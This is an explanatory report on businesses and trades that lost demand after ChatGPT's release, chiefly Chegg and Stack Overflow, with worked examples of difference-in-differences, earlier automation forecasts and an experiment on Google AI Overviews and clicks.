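# Early economic casualties of language models as evidence about how AI is deployed

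## What counts as an early casualty and how a case can be evidence

Since late 2022, a few businesses, websites and trades have lost customers quickly, and the main suspected cause is generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. The usual starting date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it). An early casualty is a business, website or trade that lost a large part of its demand after that date, with documented reason to think generative AI was a cause.

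Paid homework help is probably the best-known case. The American company Chegg sells students worked answers by subscription, and a chatbot will produce an answer for free. Far fewer programmers now take their problems to Stack Overflow, a free public site where other programmers reply. Freelance writers sell articles and product descriptions one commission at a time, often through online marketplaces, so a client can stop buying from one week to the next. Translators competed with machines long before ChatGPT, and part of their trade had already become post-editing, the paid correction of machine translations. Photographers and illustrators who license stock images, ready-made pictures for advertisements and web pages, now compete with images generated from written descriptions.

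All of this happened within four years. In December 2022 a large stock image marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-made images there if they labelled them and kept them out of certain markets, according to an abstract by Stanford's Samuel Goldberg for the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). By July 2023 del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs had measured a fall of about 16% in Stack Overflow's posts relative to four similar sites, which they reported in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). In May 2024 Google rolled out AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, according to a survey cited in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). The losses have continued,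 and in November 2026 Chegg's quarterly revenue was still 40% lower than a year earlier, as EconoTimes reported in *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a unit of work that someone can buy or do separately, such as translating a page. A job is a set of tasks. A translator, for example, also finds clients, settles terminology and takes responsibility for mistakes.

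Displacement is a fall in demand for people to do a task because AI now does it, whoever operates the AI. Economists use the word in nearly the same sense. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes a displacement effect when capital takes over tasks that labour used to perform. The definition here covers any operator because the operator is often the customer. For example, a student who asks a chatbot to solve a chemistry problem displaces the expert who would have answered it, even though no employer chose to use AI.

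*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that AI may replace a worker if it can do all of their tasks, but if it can do only some, the worker may concentrate on the rest. Several of the early casualties sell something close to a single task, such as answering a question or making a picture, so they have little other work to fall back on. That alone is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from them to salaried work.

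Forecasters mostly use exposure scores, which estimate from task descriptions how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged, for thousands of tasks, whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task counts as 1 if the chatbot alone could do that, 0.5 if it would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. For example, a hypothetical occupation might have ten equally important tasks, with a chatbot alone halving the time for two and extra software needed for four more. Its score would be (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.4.

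The weight of one half is a convention, and estimates of exposure depend heavily on it. When Eloundou and colleagues counted only what models could already do with text and code, their human raters' scores put 3% of American workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed. When they gave full credit for software not yet built, the figure was up to 49%. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer models and concluded that no data can settle how much credit such software deserves. The version of their index that they fitted to records of actual AI use has fewer exposed workers than the 2023 original at the conventional weight, but more if only direct exposure counts.

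Even a perfect exposure score would not show whether a worker is helped or displaced. Eloundou and colleagues say outright that their score does not distinguish between the two. A translator with a high score might translate twice as many pages for the same clients, or might have no clients. Early casualties are interesting largely because they are evidence about which of these happens.

### Three ways to lose a customer

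The simplest way for a language model to hurt a business is for customers to do the work themselves with a chatbot. Stack Overflow seems to be an example, with people asking a chatbot questions they would once have posted on the site. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting tended to fall most for the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript. We would expect this if programmers were switching to chatbots, because chatbots had the most text to learn from in those languages.

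Alternatively, the customer keeps buying, but from a rival who uses AI to charge less. Stock images are the clearest example, because AI-made pictures appear in the same catalogue as photographs. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg describes AI images as substitutes for human-made ones. A translation agency that now buys post-editing instead of translation is another example, although the translator keeps some of the work.

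The third possibility is that a search engine stops sending visitors. A searcher who reads the answer at the top of Google's results page doesn't need to click on the site that used to supply it. EconoTimes reports that weaker site traffic has cut into Chegg's subscriptions, but traffic figures don't show whether students read Google's answer or went straight to a chatbot. Google's answers also don't always take visitors away. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that AI Overviews raised daily comments by 12% in the Reddit forums that Google indexes, with no detectable change in the number of posts.

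These routes probably differ in speed. A customer can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, without a budget or an IT department, while a rival has to reorganise its production first. A change to a search page takes only one company's decision. It can ruin a seller whose product and price haven't changed, so a failure of this kind is rather weak evidence that AI does the seller's work well.

### Measuring a loss against a comparison

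Demand for almost anything changes over time, so comparing customer counts before and after November 2022 is not enough to isolate the effect of language models. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in an affected group over the same period.

Suppose a freelance site carries 100 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 70 a year later. Over the same year, jobs that a chatbot cannot do fall from 100 to 90. Writing has lost 30 and the comparison group 10, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a loss of 20 points:

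(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20

The comparison jobs are used to estimate how many writing jobs there would have been without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe. The estimate here is 90. It is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT, an assumption that Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call parallel trends. ChatGPT must also not have affected the comparison jobs. If it caused 5 of the 10 points they lost, the true effect on writing jobs is 25 points.

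A pre-trend is a difference in how the two groups were changing before the event. Suppose that a year before ChatGPT the site had 120 writing jobs and 110 comparison jobs. Writing was already losing 10 points a year more than the comparison group, and if that continued, half of the 20-point effect would not be due to ChatGPT. If writing had started from 130, the earlier trend would account for the whole effect.

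Ibrahim and Zaki compared several kinds of Reddit community with 90 hobby communities on subjects such as knitting and houseplants. In six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). But when Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release, the average fall was also about 18%, so the later fall is not good evidence that people were taking these questions to a chatbot.

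Researchers usually run a statistical test for a pre-trend, but passing it doesn't show that the groups would have kept moving together without the event. Groups can move together right up to the event and then diverge for an unrelated reason. Roth and colleagues give the example of boys and girls, who grow at the same pace until about 13 and then diverge, though bar mitzvahs are not the cause. The tests also miss real drifts when the data are noisy. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) describes simulations with a small drift and no true effect, in which studies that had passed the test still found an "effect" about 25% of the time, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%.

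### How a famous case misleads

A good comparison group does not correct for how the cases came to notice. People talk about Chegg because it lost its customers. This is called selection on the outcome, and *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how it can mislead. Scholars had noticed that a handful of fast-growing economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all kept organised labour weak, and had concluded that repressing labour helped growth. When Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on both growth and labour repression, the relationship vanished, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Geddes argues that looking only at the successes gives half the information needed.

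The casualties of AI sell short, self-contained digital things, but it would be the same mistake to conclude that everything of that kind is doomed without looking for examples that kept their users. Reddit has some. Ibrahim and Zaki followed 26 of its advice communities, on subjects such as law, money, health and computers, where people ask the kind of questions a chatbot can answer. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posting there rose by about 5% relative to the hobby groups, and the results exclude any fall larger than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human posting, but by the best estimate there were too few of them to hide even the 8% decline that an earlier study of Reddit had reported. Six months is early, but a theory of casualties based on Stack Overflow alone would have predicted a fall.

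Some casualties were also already in decline. Stack Overflow had been losing posts since 2016, so only the change in its rate of decline could be due to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues accounted for this by letting each site in their comparison follow its own linear trend. This is sensible, but their estimate still includes the effect of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow around the time ChatGPT was released.

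The longer the period studied, the harder it is to separate a language model's effect from other causes that overlap with it. Many Reddit communities restricted posting in the summer of 2023 to protest the company's new charges for access to its data. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI Overviews three months later. A comparison of 2022 with 2025 combines the effects of all these events with that of ChatGPT.

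A simpler error is to read a fall in market share as an equal fall in sales. Suppose a marketplace sells 100 pictures a day, all made by people. After it admits AI images, it sells 150 a day, 95 of them made by people. The human share has dropped from 100% to 63%, but human sales have dropped by only 5%.

### What a case can establish

*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) rejects the idea that a single case can contribute nothing to science. One counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim. Reddit's advice communities disprove the claim that people everywhere stop asking each other factual questions as soon as a chatbot can answer them. Stack Overflow, which charges nothing for answers, makes it hard to argue that all free services are safe from AI because they have no price to undercut.

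A case with good records can also show when an effect began. Stack Overflow's weekly figures began to fall steadily relative to the comparison sites about eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, so nothing that happened later in 2023 can have started the decline. Dates can also rule out language models as the original cause. The decline in Reddit's curiosity communities began years too early for language models to have started it.

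Cases are perhaps most useful for showing how a loss comes about. Even Geddes allows that a sample of cases with the same outcome can explain the differences among them. Basic questions made up about 33% of Stack Overflow's questions before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years later, according to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026). Because the total number of questions also fell, this does not mean that people now ask more hard questions than before, but it does suggest that they took the easy ones to the chatbot first. On Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, illustrators who did not rely on AI posted markedly less after the launch of a prominent image generator, while comic artists were less affected. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* attributes the difference to the need for a consistent style from one picture to the next in comics.

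## What was predicted about which work AI would displace first

For most of the two decades before ChatGPT, the best-known forecasts put writers and illustrators among the last workers computers would replace. Forecasters expected clerks and factory workers to be replaced first, and added drivers once self-driving cars looked feasible. They explained their reasoning in some detail, so where a forecast turns out to be wrong, we can often see which step of the argument failed.

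### Routine work first

The usual starting point is the task model that Autor, Levy and Murnane set out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They treated work as a series of tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, because computers at the time did only what a programmer had spelled out in advance.

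A task is routine in this sense if someone can write down the rules for doing it, whether or not it is dull or frequent. Millions of people drive through city traffic every day, but driving was nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules for it. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell," to make the point that people can often do things they can't explain.

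"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) predicted that computers would replace a lot of labour in routine office work, such as record-keeping, calculation and serving customers at a bank counter, and in routine manual work, such as sorting and repetitive assembly. Computers would do little to replace or help cleaners and truck drivers. They would make people more productive at nonroutine mental work, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing people.

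It may not be obvious why a computer that can't do legal writing would help someone who can. In the model, output depends on both routine and nonroutine work. A simplified version, with equal weight on each, is

Q = √((L + C) × N)

where Q is output, L is routine labour, C is computers and N is nonroutine labour. Computers do the same work as routine labour, so the two simply add up. Suppose that L + C and N are both 100, which makes output 100. Computers then become cheap, and firms buy enough of them to raise L + C to 400. Output doubles to 200. An extra unit of nonroutine work used to add 0.5 to output and now adds 1, while an extra unit of routine work now adds only 0.25. The lawyer gains from the same machine that makes the filing clerk redundant.

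American employment between 1960 and 1998 fitted this pattern. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved, with the 1960 average set at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for nonroutine tasks dealing with people had risen to the 62nd percentile, and the average for routine mental tasks had fallen to the 44th. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest.

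Writing and translation are nonroutine by this definition, so both should have been safe. But Autor and colleagues wrote only that creative and communicative tasks did not yet lend themselves to computers, and a footnote mentioned neural networks, programs that pick up patterns from examples, as a technology still under development. A language model is a neural network that learns to translate from existing text, so nobody has to write down the rules for it. If AI displaces creative work early, the logic of the task model may still be sound, with only its premise about programming out of date.

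They also warned against assuming that a machine must do everything a worker does before it can take over the work. Cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, even though the machines can't verify a signature or make conversation while counting the money. A chatbot doesn't have to be a good tutor to replace paid homework answers.

### Creative work last

In 2004 Levy and Murnane, two of the same economists, wrote that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, concluded that automation was no longer limited to routine work. They argued that, with enough data, computers could do almost any task that did not require handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creativity, or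 social skills such as persuasion.

They thought the hard part of automating creativity was telling a program what people value, because tastes vary and nobody can state them clearly enough to encode. Producing something new was easy by comparison, and a drawing program called AARON had already made thousands of pictures, which galleries around the world had shown. Their argument applies the old assumption about explicit rules to taste instead of method. Image generators and language models get around the need for such rules by learning from huge numbers of things that people have made.

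To turn the argument into numbers, Frey and Osborne used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about, out of 702. An occupation got a 1 if they thought that existing technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They then described every occupation with nine ratings from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, including manual dexterity, originality, knowledge of fine arts, negotiation and persuasion. The classifier learned from the 70 examples how the ratings went with the labels. It then gave each occupation a score f and converted the score to a probability:

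P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means 50%, for example, and a score of −3.8 means about 2%.

Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 2.1% for photographers, 3.8% for writers and authors, 8.2% for graphic designers, and 38% for interpreters and translators. None of these was among the 70 occupations they had labelled, so the probabilities depend entirely on how each occupation's ratings compare with those of other occupations. Photographers tied with fashion designers, whom they had labelled as safe. Some other writing-related jobs had much higher probabilities, with technical writers at 89% and proofreaders at 84%. Truck drivers were at 79% and telemarketers at 99%.

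It is hard to know how much to trust these numbers. Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. But the labels were their own opinions, so this shows only that the opinions were consistent. The classifier's estimates could also contradict the labels. Waiters, whom they had labelled as not automatable, were given a 94% probability of being automatable. For an occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled occupations, the estimate moves towards 50%, so the 38% for translators may partly reflect a lack of information.

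The 2.1% probability for photographers refers to automation of the whole occupation over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", so photographers could still lose some work without contradicting it. For example, a photographer might stop earning money from stock images but still shoot weddings. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. Their famous figure of 47% is the share of American employment in occupations with a probability above 70%.

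The predicted order is easier to test, because they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest first. They expected computers in the near future to replace mainly low-wage workers with little education. They placed writers near the end, far behind truck drivers. But *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation has already fallen by 20–50% on online labour markets.

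### Dates from AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016. The respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and were about a fifth of those contacted. For each of 32 milestones, a random subset of respondents estimated when AI would be able to reach it. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

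The predicted year was 2024 for translation, 2026 for a high-school essay, and 2049 for a bestselling book. AI had to translate only about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, so the 2024 date is weak evidence of when AI was expected to match professionals. The essay was for a history class and had to get a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. ChatGPT came out about three years before 2026. The book could be a novel or a short story, but it had to be good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list.

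Some of the less famous milestones are closer to what the early casualties sell. The respondents expected AI to answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access by about 2023, to write readable Python code for simple algorithms by about 2024, and to answer open-ended factual questions by about 2026. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee by about 2022, four years before the essay milestone. So these researchers, too, expected AI to take over some manual work before a fair amount of writing.

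We shouldn't take the exact years too seriously. Only 42 people answered the question about translation, and 27 the one about bestsellers. The answers also depended on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but that rose to 122 years when the question was about every *occupation*, which is logically much the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a follow-up survey from late 2019 in which the predicted dates for several near-term milestones were earlier. All of these dates are for when something becomes feasible, which may be well before anyone loses work.

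### How exposure scores work

Eloundou and colleagues published their exposure scores in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow was already losing posts because of ChatGPT, but most of the other losses came later, so the scores can count as a forecast.

Eloundou and colleagues started from 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET. For each task, the rater imagined a worker of average expertise with access to a language model that could take in 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year. Translating text scored 1, because the model alone was enough. Summarising a document of more than 2,000 words scored 0.5, because it would take extra software. Tasks that needed an image generator also scored 0.5, so illustrators get at most half credit for making pictures under the standard score. Tasks that required a lot of human contact, such as a demonstration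 in person, scored 0. The human raters mostly judged broader work activities, and the researchers derived task scores from those judgements, while GPT-4 judged the tasks directly.

Interpreters and translators are a good example. The human ratings put 76.5% of their tasks in the top category, the highest share of any occupation. Their overall score, which also counts half of the tasks that need extra software, was 82.4%. The difference is 5.9 points, so about 11.8% of the tasks need extra software, and the remaining 11.7% or so are not exposed at all. These percentages fit an occupation with 17 equally weighted tasks, of which 13 score 1, two score 0.5 and two score 0:

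(13 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 17 = 0.824

Eloundou and colleagues applied the same method to the whole economy. They estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

The individual ratings are rather noisy. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a chatbot alone would be enough. But each said yes only about 15% of the time, so two raters saying yes at random at that rate would agree on about 75% of tasks. They agreed much more closely about whole occupations. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that some results are odd. Barbers, for example, received reasonably high exposure scores.

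Even so, the contrast with the 2013 forecast is striking:

| Occupation | Probability of full automation, Frey and Osborne | Exposure score from human raters, Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 0% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% |
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84.4% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 80.6% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% |

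Full automation is a much stricter criterion than halving the time a task takes, so the levels can't be compared, but the order can. The prediction about education changed direction too. Among workers in occupations that need two to four years of preparation, 34.5% were in an occupation with more than half of its tasks exposed, compared with none of the workers in occupations that need the least preparation.

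Eloundou and colleagues stress that none of this is a forecast of job losses. They leave open whether AI helps or displaces a worker, give no timetable, and note that a high score doesn't mean AI can do the tasks without a person. They do speculate that AI might first help workers, then make their jobs more precarious, as when writers become freelancers, and later replace them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly complain that exposure scores in general measure what is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is.

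### How long it would take

Forecasters who thought AI could do a great deal still expected its effects to take years. Eloundou and colleagues argued that language models are a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, as printing and the steam engine did. The effects of such technologies unfold over decades because firms first have to find new ways of working that make use of them, a slow and expensive process that economists call co-invention.

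The assembly line, for example, spread slowly. According to Frey and Osborne, the first documented one dates from 1804, but manufacturers began to adopt continuous production on a larger scale only in the late nineteenth century. They credit electricity, which replaced steam and water power, with the shift to increasingly mechanised lines. Ford's line came in 1913 and split a one-man job into a sequence of 29.

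Computers also took decades to change office work. In data from Autor and colleagues, the average ranking of American jobs on routine mental tasks rose by 2.2 percentile points in the 1960s and hardly changed in the 1970s. It fell by 3.5 points in the 1980s, then faster between 1990 and 1998, at a rate of 4.9 points per decade.

Frey and Osborne point out that cheap labour can also delay automation, because it gives employers little reason to buy machines, and that regulation and politics can hold a technology back. When William Lee invented a knitting machine in 1589, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared the machine would make beggars of her subjects.

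But the co-invention argument applies only to tasks that require some reorganisation. A task that needs new software must wait until someone builds it and a firm adapts to it, whereas a chatbot can already do much of translation and writing alone. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that versions of the model behind ChatGPT had been available to programmers for some time, and that use rose sharply once it had a simple chat interface. They also expected adoption to be fastest where AI saved the most time, and thought that language models might speed up their own spread by helping to write the software that other uses require. The history of electricity is probably a better guide to how hospitals and insurance companies adopt AI than to how students use it for homework.

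### Four claims to test

The forecasts lead to four claims that are specific enough to check against the early casualties.

1. Routine work goes before creative work. This follows from the arguments of Autor and colleagues and of Frey and Osborne. It is wrong if writers and illustrators lose a large part of their demand while bookkeepers and truck drivers keep theirs.

2. Work with high exposure scores loses demand before work with low scores. Eloundou and colleagues did not claim this, but anyone who uses their scores to forecast job losses has to assume it. Separating desk work from manual work is too easy a test. Among desk jobs, too, the ones with higher scores should lose more.

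3. Novices lose work before experts. This claim has the weakest basis, because none of these forecasts compares beginners and experts within the same occupation. Frey and Osborne expected workers with little education to go first, and the translation milestone of Grace and colleagues assumed that AI would match an amateur before a professional. But exposure scores tend to rise with the preparation an occupation requires, which suggests the opposite. A fair test has to compare beginners and experts who do the same kind of work.

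4. Years pass between the time when AI can do a task and the time when the people who do it lose work. Testing this takes two dates for each case: the release of a model that can do the task, and the first fall in demand that stands out from the earlier trend. The claim fails if the gap is a matter of months.

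## Chegg's accounts and Stack Overflow's question counts

Chegg and Stack Overflow have left better records than most early casualties. As a listed company, Chegg has to publish its revenue every quarter, and anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions in a public database. Both records show very large declines. It is harder to tell how much of the declines chatbots caused, because both businesses were already in some trouble before ChatGPT, and Google changed its search page during the declines.

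### What Chegg sold before ChatGPT

Chegg began as a textbook rental company, according to Publishers Weekly, and later moved into subscriptions. Its main product gave students a library of worked answers and access to experts who answered new questions. BNN Bloomberg reported that subscriptions started at $15.95 a month in 2023. Chegg also sold help with writing and mathematics, a language-learning app called Busuu, and courses in job skills. It had 8.2 million subscribers during 2022.

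Chegg did well while American colleges taught remotely during the pandemic, but the boom ended a year before ChatGPT was released. In autumn 2021 their enrolment fell by 2.3%, according to On EdTech, and Chegg cut its forecast. Its shares fell by 48.8% on 2 November 2021, according to *Chegg, Inc*, the law firm Glancy Law's page for investors who sued over the fall. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said the slowdown was temporary.

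Chegg's total revenue fell by 1% in 2022, to $766.9 million, because it was giving up its textbook business. Revenue from its online services grew by 10%, but Chegg disclosed that six of those ten percentage points came from Busuu, which it had bought in January 2022.

Busuu's six points of growth on the 2021 base of about $667 million come to $40 million a year, or roughly $10 million a quarter. In the last quarter of 2022, subscription revenue was $177.5 million, 4% more than the $171 million or so of a year earlier. Without Busuu, it would have been about $167.5 million, a fall of 2%. The homework business had already stopped growing, and ChatGPT can hardly have been responsible, because it came out two-thirds of the way through that quarter.

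Not much changed in the following quarter. Fox Business reported in *Chegg shares tank on CEO's AI warning* that subscription revenue was $168.4 million, 3% lower than a year earlier. This was slightly more than the $166–168 million Chegg had forecast in early February, when Rosensweig expected growth to speed up in the second half of the year and thought advances in AI would be good for Chegg.

### The warning of May 2023

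On 1 May 2023 Rosensweig told investors that ChatGPT had not noticeably affected Chegg early in the year, but that student interest in it had jumped in March. He now believed it was reducing the number of new customers (Fortune, 2023). Chegg's shares fell about 48% the next day.

This is probably the most quoted number about any early casualty, and it is easy to misread. A share price depends on the profits that investors expect over many years. A standard simple model is

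P = E / (r − g)

where P is the price, E is next year's expected profit per share, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. Suppose E is $1 and r is 10%. If investors expect profits to grow by 4% a year, the share is worth 1 / 0.06, or $16.67. If they come to expect profits to *shrink* by 2% a year, it is worth 1 / 0.12, or $8.33. The price has halved, and the company may not have lost a single customer.

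Chegg's shares seem to have fallen for this kind of reason. Its total revenue in the quarter it had just reported was down by 7%, so most of the fall in share price must have reflected expectations about later years. The 48% fall is therefore a forecast by investors and shouldn't be counted as a second measurement of lost sales.

Share prices are still useful as evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong and because prices show when they changed their minds. But in this case it took them five months and a warning from Chegg, though some may have guessed earlier, since the shares had already lost 30% in 2023 before the warning. It is also hard to infer causes from prices. Chegg's shares fell just as far in November 2021 because of enrolment.

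Investors can also mark down a company on another company's news. *Investors pile into Pearson after AI causes crash* (Evans, 2023) reports that Pearson, a British education publisher, lost 15% of its value on the day Chegg's shares collapsed. Some experts in the City of London thought this was a good time to buy. A share price can fall even after good results if the outlook is poor. StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) reports that Chegg's quarterly sales beat analysts' estimates by 4.8%, but its revenue forecast for the next quarter was 9.9% below theirs.

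In hindsight the investors of May 2023 were right about Chegg, and perhaps not pessimistic enough.

### How much revenue Chegg lost, and when

Chegg's revenue fell much later than its share price. The revenue is seasonal, so it is best to compare the same quarter in different years. Total fourth-quarter revenue was $205.2 million in 2022. It fell 8% to about $189 million in 2023, 24% to $143.5 million in 2024 and 49% to $72.7 million in 2025. (The 2023 figure is calculated from the 24% decline that Chegg reported for 2024.) The company expects $38–40 million for the fourth quarter of 2026, a further fall of 45–48%.

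A year after ChatGPT's release, Chegg had lost less than a tenth of its revenue, and it would have lost some of that anyway. When fewer people join a subscription service, its revenue falls gradually. Suppose 100 people join each month and 20% of subscribers leave. The number of subscribers settles at 500, because 20% of 500 is 100. If only 50 people then join each month, the number falls towards 250, but it is still 378 after three months and 316 after six. This delay can explain a lag of a few months, but not why the worst year was 2025, so the pressure on new sign-ups must have kept growing.

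Chegg's totals also understate the fall in its old homework business, because they include Chegg Skilling, which sells language learning and courses in workplace skills, increasingly through employers. In early 2026 Chegg began to report the homework business separately, as Academic Services.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Academic Services | Chegg Skilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $143.5m | about $127.5m | about $16m |
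| Q3 2025 | $77.7m | $60.2m | $17.6m |
| Q4 2025 | $72.7m | $55.0m | $17.7m |
| Q1 2026 | $63.3m | $45.7m | $17.6m |
| Q3 2026 | $46.5m | $30.0m | $16.4m |

The figures for the end of 2024 are calculated from the growth rates that Chegg (2026) published. They imply that homework revenue fell by about 57% in a year, compared with 49% for the whole company. Homework revenue fell by 76% between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Some of that fall is seasonal, because the third quarter includes the summer holidays. In its plan for 2023, Chegg expected 22% of the year's subscription revenue in the third quarter and 28% in the fourth. Adjusting for this reduces the fall to about 70%.

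Skilling was supposed to be the part of Chegg that grew. Its revenue was up 11% at the end of 2025 and 9% in the first quarter of 2026, when Chegg still expected double-digit growth for the year. But by the third quarter it was 6% lower than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Skilling now makes up 35% of Chegg's revenue, up from 11% at the end of 2024, almost entirely because revenue from the rest of the business has shrunk.

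In October 2025 Chegg cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff. It blamed the "new realities of AI" and a drop in visitors from Google (Lutz, 2025, *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*). Rosensweig, who had stepped down as chief executive, came back to run the company. Most of the 388 presumably lost their jobs because customers had left rather than because AI had taken over their tasks, although Chegg also says that its own use of AI helped lower its costs.

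### Fewer students, chatbots or Google

Chegg's decline has three plausible causes, and the end of the pandemic boom is the easiest to assess. It explains why the homework business was shrinking by 2–3% a year around the time ChatGPT appeared. American enrolment fell by a similar amount, but it would have had to fall by more than half to explain a drop of 57% in one year. Chegg also said that new subscriptions had been recovering since mid-2022.

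The effects of chatbots and AI Overviews are much harder to separate. Chegg blames both, but it has a reason to stress Google's part because it is suing Google. In February 2026 it still listed the outcome of the lawsuit among its business uncertainties, along with the speed and scale of AI Overviews.

People who see an AI Overview click less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used records of ordinary browsing and found that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited inside the Overview only 1% of the time. But Google decides which searches get an Overview, and it may choose questions that a sentence or two can answer, so people might have clicked less on those pages anyway.

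An experiment can avoid this problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It changed nothing for 396 people. It removed every AI Overview for 374 others before they could see it, and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or bypassed the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat this group as exploratory.

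Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. That is a reduction of 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. On searches without an Overview, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that they were alike in other respects. More than 95% of people in the two groups either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure.

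Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, and the first ordinary result lost the most clicks. A site that ranked first for a homework question would therefore be likely to suffer. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably, so such a site could still attract visitors from Google, but it would have to pay for ads to reach people who used to come for free.

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an Overview, so the effect on all searches is smaller. With Overviews, the average number of clicks per search is

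0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525

and without them it is

0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622

where 0.63 is the number of clicks on a search that produces no Overview. The overall loss is about 16%. People also did not search more often when they had Overviews, which might otherwise have made up for some of the lost clicks.

This effect is too small to explain Chegg's decline. Even if every search that used to lead to Chegg now showed an Overview, the site would lose 39.8% of those visitors. But Chegg's website lost an estimated 61% of its visits in the year to April 2026 alone, and Google had introduced Overviews a year before that period began. The loss of new customers that Rosensweig described in 2023 also came before Overviews existed.

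Overviews may have hurt Chegg more than the average site. Homework questions often have a single short answer, and a student who has read it for free is unlikely to pay Chegg for it. The people in the experiment were 38 years old on average, and most were probably not looking up homework questions. Chegg also reports that it retains existing subscribers at a high rate while traffic falls. This is consistent with students no longer finding the site, but it could also be that students who prefer chatbots never sign up and only loyal subscribers remain.

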